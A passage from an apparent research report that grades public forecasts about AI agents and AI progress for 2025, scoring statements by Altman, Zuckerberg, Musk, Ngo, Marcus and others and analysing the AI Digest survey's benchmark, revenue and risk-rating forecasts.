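Comparing a public statement with a prediction platform is fair only if the platform's forecast is from the same day. Metaculus averages a user's score over the whole time a question is open, so a user can improve their score by updating in November on later news, while a chief executive who spoke once in January cannot.

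### Words in place of probabilities

Many public forecasts say "likely" or "may", and a grader who turns these words into probabilities adds an assumption. Official scales define "likely" differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% for the UN's climate panel and 60% to 90% for NATO. If a "likely" event fails to happen, the forecaster loses 1.3 bits if the grader read the word as 60% and 3.3 bits if the grader read it as 90%. That 2-bit difference is larger than the gap between the two groups on the Olympiad question.

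Ordinary use varies even more. In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies by Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), the average reading of "common" ranged from 34% to 71%. Experts disagree too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%.

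A grader can still score "likely" at both ends of a range, say 60% and 90%, and report both scores. Forecasts that say only "may", like the second half of Amodei's statement, stay unscored.

### How little one forecast shows

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast can hardly test this. If the 65% reading is right, Amodei gave himself about a one-in-three chance of being wrong, so one miss is consistent with good calibration. The Olympiad result is stronger evidence against the superforecasters' calibration, because a 2.3% event should happen about once in 43 questions, but anyone who answers hundreds of such questions should expect a few of these events.

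Ten forecasts are also too few to measure calibration well. Someone whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated will still find six or fewer of ten outcomes inside them about 12% of the time, even if the questions are unrelated. Metaculus had this problem when it first ranked users by their average score. The winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It now brings anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40 by adding imaginary ones with a score of zero.

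Few public figures have made 40 dated forecasts about agents, let alone with probabilities. Even for those who have, a good record on precise questions about the next year may not carry over to vague ones about the next decade, as Sarma and colleagues warn.

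## Scoring company leaders, researchers and sceptics

Many of the best-known forecasts about agents in 2025 came from individuals speaking in their own name. A grader can treat them alike by recording the same items for each: the exact words, the date, the deadline, the strict and charitable readings, the outcome on 31 December 2025, and the verdict. Some of the statements depend on a "may" or a "maybe" with no probability attached, so they get no score. It is still worth judging under both readings whether the event happened, because that is what people have argued about.

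### Altman on agents joining the workforce

In an essay posted at the start of January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that these might "materially change the output of companies". The deadline is clear, but others soon dropped the hedge. VentureBeat (2025) quoted the sentence correctly the next day, but below a subheading announcing that agents "will join the workforce this year". In December, Kell (2025) wrote in *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* that Altman had said agents "would finally" do so.

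The strict reading follows VentureBeat's coverage on the day, which reported that companies could soon add to their staff, or even replace some of it, with assistants that finish several tasks with little back-and-forth. On this reading, agents had to do many kinds of staff work at companies in general and noticeably change what those companies produced. On the charitable reading, one kind of work at some companies is enough, but agents still had to noticeably change output. Salesforce had been selling customer-service agents since October 2024, so a few agents had arguably joined the workforce before Altman wrote.

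Newport's case against the forecast is strongest when the forecast is read strictly. Newport takes "join the workforce" to mean that someone can assign a project to an agent as they would to an employee, and Altman's own writing supports this reading. In another essay on 9 February, Altman wrote that agents would "eventually feel like virtual co-workers" and asked readers to imagine a million of them in every field of knowledge work. By December no other kind of work had an equivalent of the coding agents, and OpenAI's own general agent had spent fourteen minutes failing to operate a drop-down menu. That is one anecdote, but wider measurements support it, since the best agents completed only about 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Newport also quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, who spoke of "overpredictions going on in the industry" and preferred to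 call this the decade of the agent.

Newport's chronology is weaker. He writes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become good at programming "in previous years", so the test for 2025 was whether the skill would spread to other work. But Anthropic first released Claude Code, as a preview, in February 2025, so his account leaves out the year's main success. Newport also concludes that nobody knows how to build the promised digital employees, but one disappointing year can't support such a broad claim. In 2026 an agent completed about a sixth of the same freelance projects. That is still poor performance, but it suggests that digital employees are late rather than unachievable.

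The case for Altman depends on the word "first" and on his writing "companies" without saying how many. By September, Claude Code's annualised revenue exceeded $500 million, and by October AI was writing about half of the merged code at Anthropic. The February essay singled out the software engineering agent as one that OpenAI expected "to be particularly important", so reading the forecast as mainly about programming doesn't require hindsight.

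Firms outside the AI industry also used agents. Kell describes Capital One's Chat Concierge, which answers car buyers' questions for dealers and arranges test drives. The bank says it is 55% more successful at turning enquiries into sales. PepsiCo's agents sped up software testing and found gaps that staff would have missed, according to the executive in charge. Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for its agent platform, and the agent on its own support site had handled more than two million customer interactions.

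These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The figures come from companies that built or sold the agents, and Capital One's 55% has no stated comparison. The property firm JLL had 34 agents, but they were still in "discovery and development". Kell also cites a Deloitte survey in which only 11% of organisations were actively using agents in production. Figures about deals and chats also don't show a change in output. Even in programming, METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down early in the year, and METR could not determine from its follow-up how much AI helped later.

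On balance, the January forecast did not come true on the strict reading but probably did, in software, on the charitable one. In June 2025 Altman said that the year had brought "agents that can do real cognitive work", but this describes what agents can do and omits their effect on companies' output, the harder half of the forecast.

The dispute with Newport does not affect Altman's score, because Altman said "may". Even if a grader treated the word as an even chance, Altman would lose one bit whether or not the event happened.

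The February essay also contains an unhedged forecast that people in 2025 would "mostly spend their time in the same way" as in 2024. It was true on any reasonable reading. It was also easy to get right, but it is worth scoring because someone collecting bold quotations would pass over it.

### Weil's promise and Benioff's revolution

A couple of weeks after Altman's essay, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025*, he said he thought 2025 was the year ChatGPT would go from "this super smart thing" to "doing things in the real world for you". His examples were filling out online forms and booking restaurants, and he later added, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." Newport wrote that article too, but his blog post gives the second example as hotel rooms. Checking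 the interview should settle which he said, but the verdict is the same either way.

"I think" is a much firmer commitment than "may", so this forecast can be scored. Read strictly, it means that ordinary users could hand such errands to ChatGPT and expect them to get done. That was false, although the evidence is thinner than most retrospectives suggest. It consists mainly of reporters' failed attempts and the mixed results of OpenAI's small tests in January. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for restaurant bookings in December 2025.

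Read charitably, Weil's forecast was that ChatGPT would gain the ability to act on websites, however clumsily. This came true in July, when OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT. But Weil deserves little credit as a forecaster. OpenAI launched Operator that same January, with a dinner reservation among its demonstrations, so he was largely describing his own company's release plans. A correct forecast of this kind is evidence that the company shipped what it intended to, but hardly evidence that its executives can predict how well a product will work.

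Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, claimed in early 2025 that agents would bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport writes that Benioff expected this "imminently", but that word is Newport's, and the quoted phrase gives no date. "Worth trillions" could mean revenue, savings or the eventual size of a market. If a grader set a deadline of the end of 2025 and counted sales, the claim would fail, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of only about $30 billion that December. But Benioff specified neither a deadline nor a measure, so the forecast is unscorable. Kell notes that Salesforce's investors had hoped for faster adoption of its agents by December, which reflects on the company's sales pitch but doesn't settle the forecast.

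### Musk on AI smarter than any person

Taylor and Marcus both list Elon Musk's 2024 forecast, but in different words. Taylor quotes him as saying that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus quotes a looser version from April 2024, in which Musk says "My guess is" that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". These are probably separate statements, but they express the same belief, so a careful collector would record both and count them once.

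The looser version is fairer to score. An ordinary listener would take it to mean that an AI system would outdo the cleverest person at intellectual work generally by about the end of 2025. That did not happen, even allowing a few extra months for "around". AI systems had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but they failed at almost all the freelance projects and still lost to people in some programming contests.

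Taylor marks the forecast "mostly false" and adds that jagged capabilities make it hard to evaluate. An AI system can be far better than any person at one task and worse than a child at another, so "smarter" has no single meaning. A charitable reading, that AI merely knows more than any one person, breaks the rule against counting what was already true, because language models had already read far more than anyone could by April 2024. The forecast is false on both readings. If "probably" means between 60% and 90%, Musk's penalty is between 1.3 and 3.3 bits.

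### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that "Probably in 2025" Meta and the other companies working on the technology would have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and "can write code", as transcribed in Nolan (2025), *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*. He expected it to be very expensive to run at first. He said AI engineers would build much of the code in Meta's apps "over time", but gave no date for that. People often quote him as having said that AI would replace Meta's mid-level engineers in 2025, which is a broader claim than the one he made.

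Later that month he repeated the idea in a weaker form. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would focus on building an agent with the abilities "of around a good mid-level engineer". This is a goal, so a grader shouldn't count it as a second forecast.

In April Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for "these efforts". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) said that "the goal posts have moved". That is partly unfair, because the January forecast was about having a capable system and the April one was about how much of the code it would write. The headline also applied the April forecast to all of Meta, whereas the fuller quotation in Taylor's list suggests that "these efforts" were Meta's own AI projects. The April forecast's deadline fell between April and October 2026, so it can't be scored on what happened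 by the end of 2025. Zuckerberg had not become more cautious about the agents' ability, since he said in April that they would write better code than the average very good person on the team.

Taken strictly, the January forecast was false. It required an AI that could do a mid-level engineer's job at Meta and its competitors. That job includes long, loosely specified work in a large code base, where agents were still weak at the end of 2025.

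The charitable reading relies on the words "can write code", so the system only has to match such an engineer at coding when someone else has defined the task. Leading agents were probably close to that by December 2025, when the best of them resolved about 81% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. But Zuckerberg said "we at Meta", and the best scores on Cybench and RE-Bench came from Anthropic's and Google's models. Radical Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, describes the debut of Meta's flagship Llama 4 as disappointing and reports that Meta then spent about $14 billion to bring in the head of Scale AI and part of that company. The charitable verdict is therefore a partial, because the industry got roughly what he described but he had named his own company first.

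### Number one in competitive programming

In a talk at the University of Tokyo in early 2025, Altman described OpenAI's progress using rankings in competitive programming, where people solve set problems against the clock and a computer scores the results. According to the excerpts in *We’re doing this new project called Stargate which has about 100 times*, he said that OpenAI's first reasoning model ranked around millionth in the world, a later one reached the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He said an internal model was by then around 50th, "and maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year".

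The forecast gets no score because of the "maybe". Whether the event happened is still worth checking, because contests give unusually clear results and AI systems entered several in 2025.

| Contest in 2025 | OpenAI's system | Other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| International Olympiad in Informatics (school students) | Sixth, against 330 people | |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, heuristic division | Second, against 12 people | |
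| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithmic division | Not good enough to compete | |
| ICPC World Finals (university teams) | 12 of 12 problems; would have placed first | Google's Gemini: 10 of 12; would have placed second |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 (December) | | Sakana AI's agent: first, against 804 people |

The ICPC result is the best evidence for Altman's forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system had the same five hours as the students and sent its solutions to an official judge. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, as many as the best human team, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions. However, the human competitors were the best student teams, not the best programmers in the world.

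The AtCoder finals in Tokyo had stronger opponents. In the heuristic division, contestants spend ten hours improving their score on an open-ended optimisation problem. OpenAI's model led for most of the contest, but Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat it by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The algorithmic division requires exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says that OpenAI's 2025 models weren't good enough to take part.

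Altman's figures of 175th and 50th were places in a ranking of individuals, so the natural strict reading of "number one" is first place in such a ranking. Winning a single contest falls well short of that. In December, Sakana AI's agent, which used OpenAI's and Google's models and cost about $1,300 in total to run, won a four-hour heuristic contest, but its results over all the contests it had entered gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place. Google's estimate for its own system was higher but still short of first place. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, compared it to the world's top 20 coders, based on internal tests with older ICPC problems.

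OpenAI met the strict reading of Altman's forecast in the summer of 2026, roughly half a year late, when its system won both divisions of the AtCoder finals. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five algorithmic problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said that six months earlier they could not have solved most of those problems. That would have been around the turn of the year, so his remark is good evidence that the strict reading was still false at Altman's deadline. On the charitable reading, which requires first place in a major contest, the forecast came true on time at the ICPC.

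In the same talk, Altman said there was still "a lot of research" to do before OpenAI would have a coding agent, if the transcriber filled in his words correctly. He was slightly too optimistic about contests and, it seems, too cautious about coding agents, which turned out to be the year's success. Contest problems come with a complete statement and an automatic judge, which engineers mostly lack, so there was little reason to expect AI to improve at contests and engineering at the same pace.

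### Ngo's list from 2023

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made a much longer-range forecast. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) listed ten things that neural networks would do by the end of 2025, each with a probability above 50%, and four things that the best humans would still do better. He called these predictions mostly intuitions. He wrote that he really expected the advances in closer to two years, but he allowed 2.75 years because other people would judge the results by different standards, a margin that few forecasters include.

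Five items on the list are about agents, meaning systems that work through many steps on their own. Most of the list is about other subjects, such as short films, award-winning stories and romantic attachment to chatbots.

The first is that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones. This is true on a charitable reading, because by December 2025 coding agents could turn a description into a simple working web app and put it online. A strict reading requires no human help at any stage, including distribution, and the available evidence isn't enough to tell how often agents managed that.

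The second is that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. This is a very demanding claim, and it is false. The best system still failed more than a quarter of the simple desktop jobs in OSWorld. There are good reasons to distrust that benchmark, but it would be hard to argue that the true failure rate was near zero. The forecast would still be false if "any task" were changed to "most tasks", because AI was only about level with ordinary people on the benchmark, and Ngo forecast that it would beat any human.

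Two of Ngo's forecasts remain unsettled. He expected AI to pass the 2023 version of the autonomous replication tests that evaluators had used on GPT-4. Evaluators have since moved on to other tests, and scores on those don't settle the forecast. He also expected AI systems to cooperate on a complex task, such as writing a thousand-line function, without any training in working together. Agents did divide up work in 2025, but outsiders can't check whether companies had trained them to work together.

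The last item, that the best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days", was true. GPT-5 had an even chance of success on software tasks that take people about three and a half hours, and "robustly" requires much better than even odds.

The scoring is simple if each probability was only just above one half. Each hit then adds slightly less than one bit to the penalty and each miss slightly more, so the list could hardly get a very good or a very bad score. A reader of Ngo's post also turned the items into questions on the prediction site Manifold, and writing such questions is the right time to settle the wording.

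Ngo's framework contains another forecast that is harder to score. In his terms, a "t-AGI" is a system that would outdo the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work, provided the experts get only time t for each task. He thought that the systems of 2023 were close to the one-minute level and a couple of years away from one hour. In a reply to a comment he gave a different estimate: the systems were at one second, and t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. Over 2.75 years that gives

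10^(2.75 / 1.5) ≈ 68

or a little over a minute by the end of 2025. The two answers differ by a factor of about fifty. METR's time horizons can't decide between them, because they cover software tasks and don't require the AI to beat an expert. Ngo's one-hour level includes exams, at which AI did very well in 2025, but also online errands, at which it did not.

### Taelin's bet

Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered in 2024 to bet up to $100,000 that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems "as competently as myself" in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Taylor marks the forecast false.

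The definition is better than most because theorem proving gives a clear pass or fail on each problem. But it doesn't specify a set of theorems or a judge, and "as competently as" depends on how well Taelin himself would do. More importantly, the system had to belong to HOC. Other companies' models improved a great deal at formal proofs during 2025, but Taelin's forecast, as worded, doesn't cover their work. The forecast is therefore false on both readings.

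An offer to bet also implies a probability. Even odds would have meant that Taelin thought success more likely than not, but he gave no odds, so nobody can calculate a log score. In 2025 he called AGI in 2026 "more likely than not".

Another forecast on Taylor's list suits this test because it names an agent. In 2025 an X user, kimmonismus, wrote that after six more months of improvement, Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. That October, Manus had the highest score on the Remote Labor Index, 2.5%.

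### Marcus's predictions for 2025

Marcus published 25 predictions at New Year, 17 with high confidence, 6 with medium and 2 with low. Several of the 25 concern agents directly. A year later, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

The most relevant forecast is that agents would be "endlessly hyped" but "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". This was true of agents for web errands and office work. The exception makes the forecast hard to falsify. The success of coding agents doesn't contradict it if programming counts as a very narrow use, and even if it doesn't, those agents often failed on long tasks. But the forecast misses that an agent that fails one time in five, though unreliable, can still be very useful to a programmer whose tests catch most of the failures.

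Marcus's most precise prediction was that "No single system will solve more than 4" of the ten Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of 2025. These come from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on 30 December 2024. If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would break even on those terms if his chance of winning were

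20,000 / 22,000 ≈ 91%

so the odds imply a very confident forecast, although a bet for charity is a looser guide to belief than one for profit.

Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, or learning almost any new video game within hours. Others require expert skill, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. Three require work good enough to win a Pulitzer for a book, an Oscar for a screenplay or a Nobel Prize for a discovery. A reader commented that these go beyond what general intelligence should require.

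Marcus's prediction for 2025 was true. Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the task of reading a novel and answering questions about it, but not four of the ten tasks. The judges of the bet won't rule until after 2027, so this verdict relies on the assessments of Taylor and Marcus himself, but the margin is comfortable. The three prize-winning tasks were out of reach, so a single system would have had to pass five of the other seven to prove Marcus wrong. A generous grader might have passed it on three: novels, short biographies and legal briefs.

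Two more of the high-confidence predictions were true and easy. Marcus said that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. As a reader pointed out, even 5% in a single year would be enormous. He also said, in answer to Musk, that AGI would not arrive in 2025. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* shows a 4% chance that it would. A forecaster at 4% loses 0.06 bits when AGI doesn't arrive, so even complete certainty could improve on the crowd by only that much.

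The sixteen hits also overlap. Three of the seventeen predictions are that generative AI will continue to be unreliable, to hallucinate (state false things as fact) and to make mistakes in reasoning, and the one about agents largely follows from these. If a much more reliable kind of model had appeared in 2025, all four would have failed, so a count of sixteen out of seventeen overstates the number of independent successes. The count also leaves out the eight predictions that Marcus held with less confidence. One of those, that firms would be tentative about putting AI into large-scale production, fits the adoption surveys well. Another was that 2025 "could well be" the year in which AI companies' valuations started to fall, and Marcus was still expecting the fall at the end of the year.

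### The verdicts

The table lists the verdicts on forecasts about agents and about AI in general. Every forecast has a deadline at or around the end of 2025, except Benioff's, which has none. For unscored forecasts, the two middle columns show whether the event happened.

| Forecast | Made | Strict reading | Charitable reading | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce and change output | January 2025 | Did not happen | Happened, in software | No: "may" |
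| Altman: people spend their time mostly as in 2024 | February 2025 | True | True | Yes |
| Altman: "maybe" number one in competitive programming | Early 2025 | Did not happen; about half a year late | Happened, at one contest | No: "maybe" |
| Weil: ChatGPT does things in the real world | January 2025 | False | True | Yes |
| Benioff: digital labour revolution | Early 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable | No: no deadline |
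| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | April 2024 | False | False | Yes |
| Zuckerberg: an AI mid-level engineer | January 2025 | False | Partial | Yes |
| Ngo: AI builds and distributes whole apps | 2023 | Unsettled | True | Charitable reading only |
| Ngo: AI beats anyone at ten-minute computer tasks | 2023 | False | False | Yes |
| Ngo: AI passes the 2023 replication tests | 2023 | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |
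| Ngo: AI systems cooperate without training for it | 2023 | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |
| Ngo: people still better at plans over several days | 2023 | True | True | Yes |
| Taelin: AGI at HOC | 2024 | False | False | Yes |
| Marcus: agents hyped but unreliable | New Year 2025 | True | True | Yes |
| Marcus: no system solves more than four of the ten tasks | New Year 2025 | True | True | Yes |
| Marcus: no AGI | New Year 2025 | True | True | Yes |
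| Marcus: under 10% of the workforce replaced | New Year 2025 | True | True | Yes |

Company leaders made four of the forecasts that can be scored. Only one, Altman's remark that daily life would not change much, is true on the strict reading. On the charitable reading, two are true and one is partly true. Counting Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, which failed on both readings, would bring the total to five.

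### Does dislike of AI make for bad forecasts?

The sceptics score well in this table, which seems at odds with a criticism that the journalist Kelsey Piper made that December. Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, reviewed people's predictions for 2025 and found that those based on feeling had done very badly. Piper didn't blame anyone for hating AI but warned that "It makes you really bad at predicting it". People who dislike the technology tend to assume that it must be incompetent or useless, although whether AI is good, whether it works and whether it matters economically are separate questions. Piper also criticised people who like technology and therefore expect AI to make everyone richer without much disruption.

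Marcus, a harsh critic of the industry, correctly forecast what AI could not do but made mistakes about money. Looking back on 2024, he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round, let alone at a valuation above $150 billion. He then suggested that valuations might start to fall in 2025. This fits Piper's criticism quite well, since someone who correctly sees that a product is unreliable can go on to assume that few people will pay for it.

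But people can make that kind of mistake without disliking AI. Respondents to AI Digest's survey showed no obvious hostility to it, and their median forecast for the leading companies' revenue was about half the true figure.

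## Scoring surveys, tournaments and prediction platforms

Surveys and prediction platforms are easier to grade than statements by company leaders, because everyone answers the same question with a number and the organisers write the resolution criteria beforehand. Scores still depend on who takes part and what the organisers tell them about the starting point, and both mattered a good deal in 2025.

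### Who answered the AI Digest survey

AI Digest kept its survey open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering the data. It advertised the survey on Twitter, on its mailing list and through the organisers' own networks. Some respondents probably came because AI researchers they followed had shared their forecasts. Every question was optional, and 317 to 380 people answered each quantitative question.

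Epoch AI describes the group as fairly junior. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

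These views are common among people who work on AI safety, so the survey can't show how machine-learning researchers in general, or the public, would have done. But Epoch AI thinks the respondents expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else in the world, so where even their forecasts were too low, most other people's would presumably have been lower still.

### How the median forecasts did

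The table gives the starting value, the median forecast and the outcome for the seven numerical questions. Where there are two starting values, the second is the best score after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The last column is the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
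| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

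The benchmark forecasts were accurate overall. Those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although the FrontierMath median combines forecasts from before o3, which were much too low, with later ones that were somewhat too high.

The respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some argued that companies tune their models for this benchmark, that its tasks suit reasoning models, and that scores usually rise quickly towards the ceiling once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that the best score stopped at 81%. Part of the explanation may be that the starting score of 71.7% was misleading. AI Digest rejected it because OpenAI had counted the best of five attempts by o3, whereas a programmer fixing a real bug can't check several attempts against the hidden tests. Under AI Digest's rules, the best score at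 the end of December 2024 was 62%. The median forecast therefore required a gain of 26 points, and the actual gain was 19. The forecast has a skill of 0.62 against a baseline of no change from 62%, much better than its 0.23 against no change from 71.7%.

By contrast, respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written and found two likely causes. Some respondents said the tasks were hard without looking at the trend in scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny, but Anthropic published a score of 82%.

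The survey materials also gave too low a starting value for Cybench, 35% when o1 had already scored 45%. The median forecast was 27 points above that starting value. Adding 27 points to 45% instead gives 72%, which would have missed by 10 points rather than 20. This correction is crude, because points become harder to gain near the top of a benchmark, but it suggests that respondents were less wrong about the pace of progress than they appear in the table.

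The question about public concern uses Gallup's monthly poll. A share of 2% would have put technology level with education or crime, judging by Gallup's results for April 2025. Some respondents who forecast shares above 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to catch the public's attention during the year. Epoch AI compares the error to economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate how much their technology matters, but it also suspects that many people picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

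### Were the respondents overconfident?

On each numerical question, between 35% and 39% of respondents also gave an 80% interval. On average, 77% of these intervals contained the outcome, so they were slightly too narrow. Most of the shortfall comes from revenue and Cybench, the two questions for which AI Digest had supplied an out-of-date starting value. Respondents who trusted that value would have centred their intervals too low, so the poor coverage reflects the organisers' mistake as well as the respondents' overconfidence.

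The revenue intervals also look better than their 57.7% coverage suggests. The outcome was almost double the median forecast, yet 64 of the 111 intervals contained it.

The high coverage on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that those respondents judged their own uncertainty better, because the median was only seven points off and even fairly narrow intervals could include the outcome. The OSWorld figure is less certain than the others because it probably refers to Epoch AI's first result of 66.3%, not the revised 72.6%.

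An older record from Metaculus gives much clearer evidence of overconfidence. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* looked at 16 numerical questions and found that only two outcomes fell within the middle 50% of the forecast, compared with the eight expected from well-calibrated forecasts. If the questions were unrelated, well-calibrated forecasts would capture two or fewer outcomes about once in 500 times. Both of the captured outcomes were counts of papers published on a topic in a given year, which are fairly easy to extrapolate.

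### The revenue miss

AI Digest asked about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It left out companies such as Google and Microsoft because outsiders can't easily separate their AI sales from the rest of their business. The starting value of $4.7 billion consisted of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. The OpenAI figure was outdated, as its annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion by December 2024. Adding about $0.9 billion for Anthropic gives Epoch AI's corrected total of $6.4 billion.

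The median forecast of $16 billion implies a growth factor of

16 / 4.7 = 3.4

and applying the same factor to the corrected starting value gives

3.4 × 6.4 = $21.8 billion

The outcome was 1.9 times the original forecast but only 1.4 times the adjusted one. In base-2 logarithms, the error shrinks from −0.93 to −0.48. By this calculation, the low starting value caused about half of the miss. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold during 2025.

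This adjustment is right only if respondents took $4.7 billion to be the December figure. AI Digest had labelled OpenAI's number as August's, so a careful respondent would have allowed for sixteen months of growth. Growing 3.4-fold in sixteen months equals 2.5-fold in a year, which fits the two- to threefold annual growth that Epoch AI found in many of the explanations. At that pace, $4.7 billion in August becomes $6.4 billion in December. A respondent who reasoned this way had already corrected the starting value, so the whole miss came from expecting revenue to grow 2.5-fold in 2025. The growth forecast was therefore off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, depending on how many respondents noticed the date.

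Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, which is lower when revenue is rising. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much. Of the 33 explanations for the revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly to the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. Anyone who multiplied the supplied starting value by a growth factor would have reached the same number under either interpretation.

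The survey materials also contained a reason to forecast more. They mentioned OpenAI's projection that it would earn $11.6 billion over the whole of 2025. If its revenue rose in a straight line from an annualized $5.5 billion at the start of the year, the rate at the end would have to be

2 × 11.6 − 5.5 = $17.7 billion

This is more than the median forecast for all three companies, and it would be higher if growth sped up during the year. The company's projection was a better guide than the respondents' median, though they had good reason to distrust a company's projection about itself.

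On Manifold, a site where people mostly bet with play money, the market *Will Anthropic reach $4B annualized revenue by end of 2025* resolved yes on 1 July, and *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025* resolved yes on 31 July. Those two thresholds add up to $16 billion, so revenue had reached the median forecast for December about five months early, even without counting xAI.

The revenue total used as the outcome mixes two definitions of revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that OpenAI counts only its share of sales through cloud companies, while Anthropic counts the customer's full payment. If Anthropic had used OpenAI's method, the total would have been lower, but probably still well above $16 billion.

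### OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI's framework at the time rated each area as low, medium, high or critical, based on what a model could do before the company added safeguards. The model autonomy rating is the most relevant to agents because it covers a model's ability to adapt, improve itself and avoid shutdown.

| Risk | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
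|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unresolved | None |

The average Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Without the question in the third row, the average is 0.14, which is fairly good. In May 2025, after OpenAI had replaced the framework, AI Digest said it would leave that question unresolved because OpenAI now rated these threats differently. Epoch AI marked it as "yes" in its final table because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old threshold.

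If the final verdict is right, respondents erred partly by focusing on one half of the threshold. A model could reach "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued, correctly in Epoch AI's view, that truly new threats would be hard for a model to develop. But they underestimated how much models would help people with little expertise, which was enough on its own to reach "high".

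These questions partly test whether people can predict OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI sets the thresholds, rates its own models and can change the categories, as it did that April. By then, the autonomy rating had risen with o3-mini and the cybersecurity rating with Deep Research, so both forecasts could already be scored.

### Cotra and the other high-ranking forecasters

Cotra, who came third in the survey, answered it on 13 December 2024. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported having been too optimistic about almost every benchmark and "much too bearish" about revenue. The exception was FrontierMath, because o3's results came out about a week after Cotra answered. The forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were fine, and the forecast of public concern was somewhat too high.

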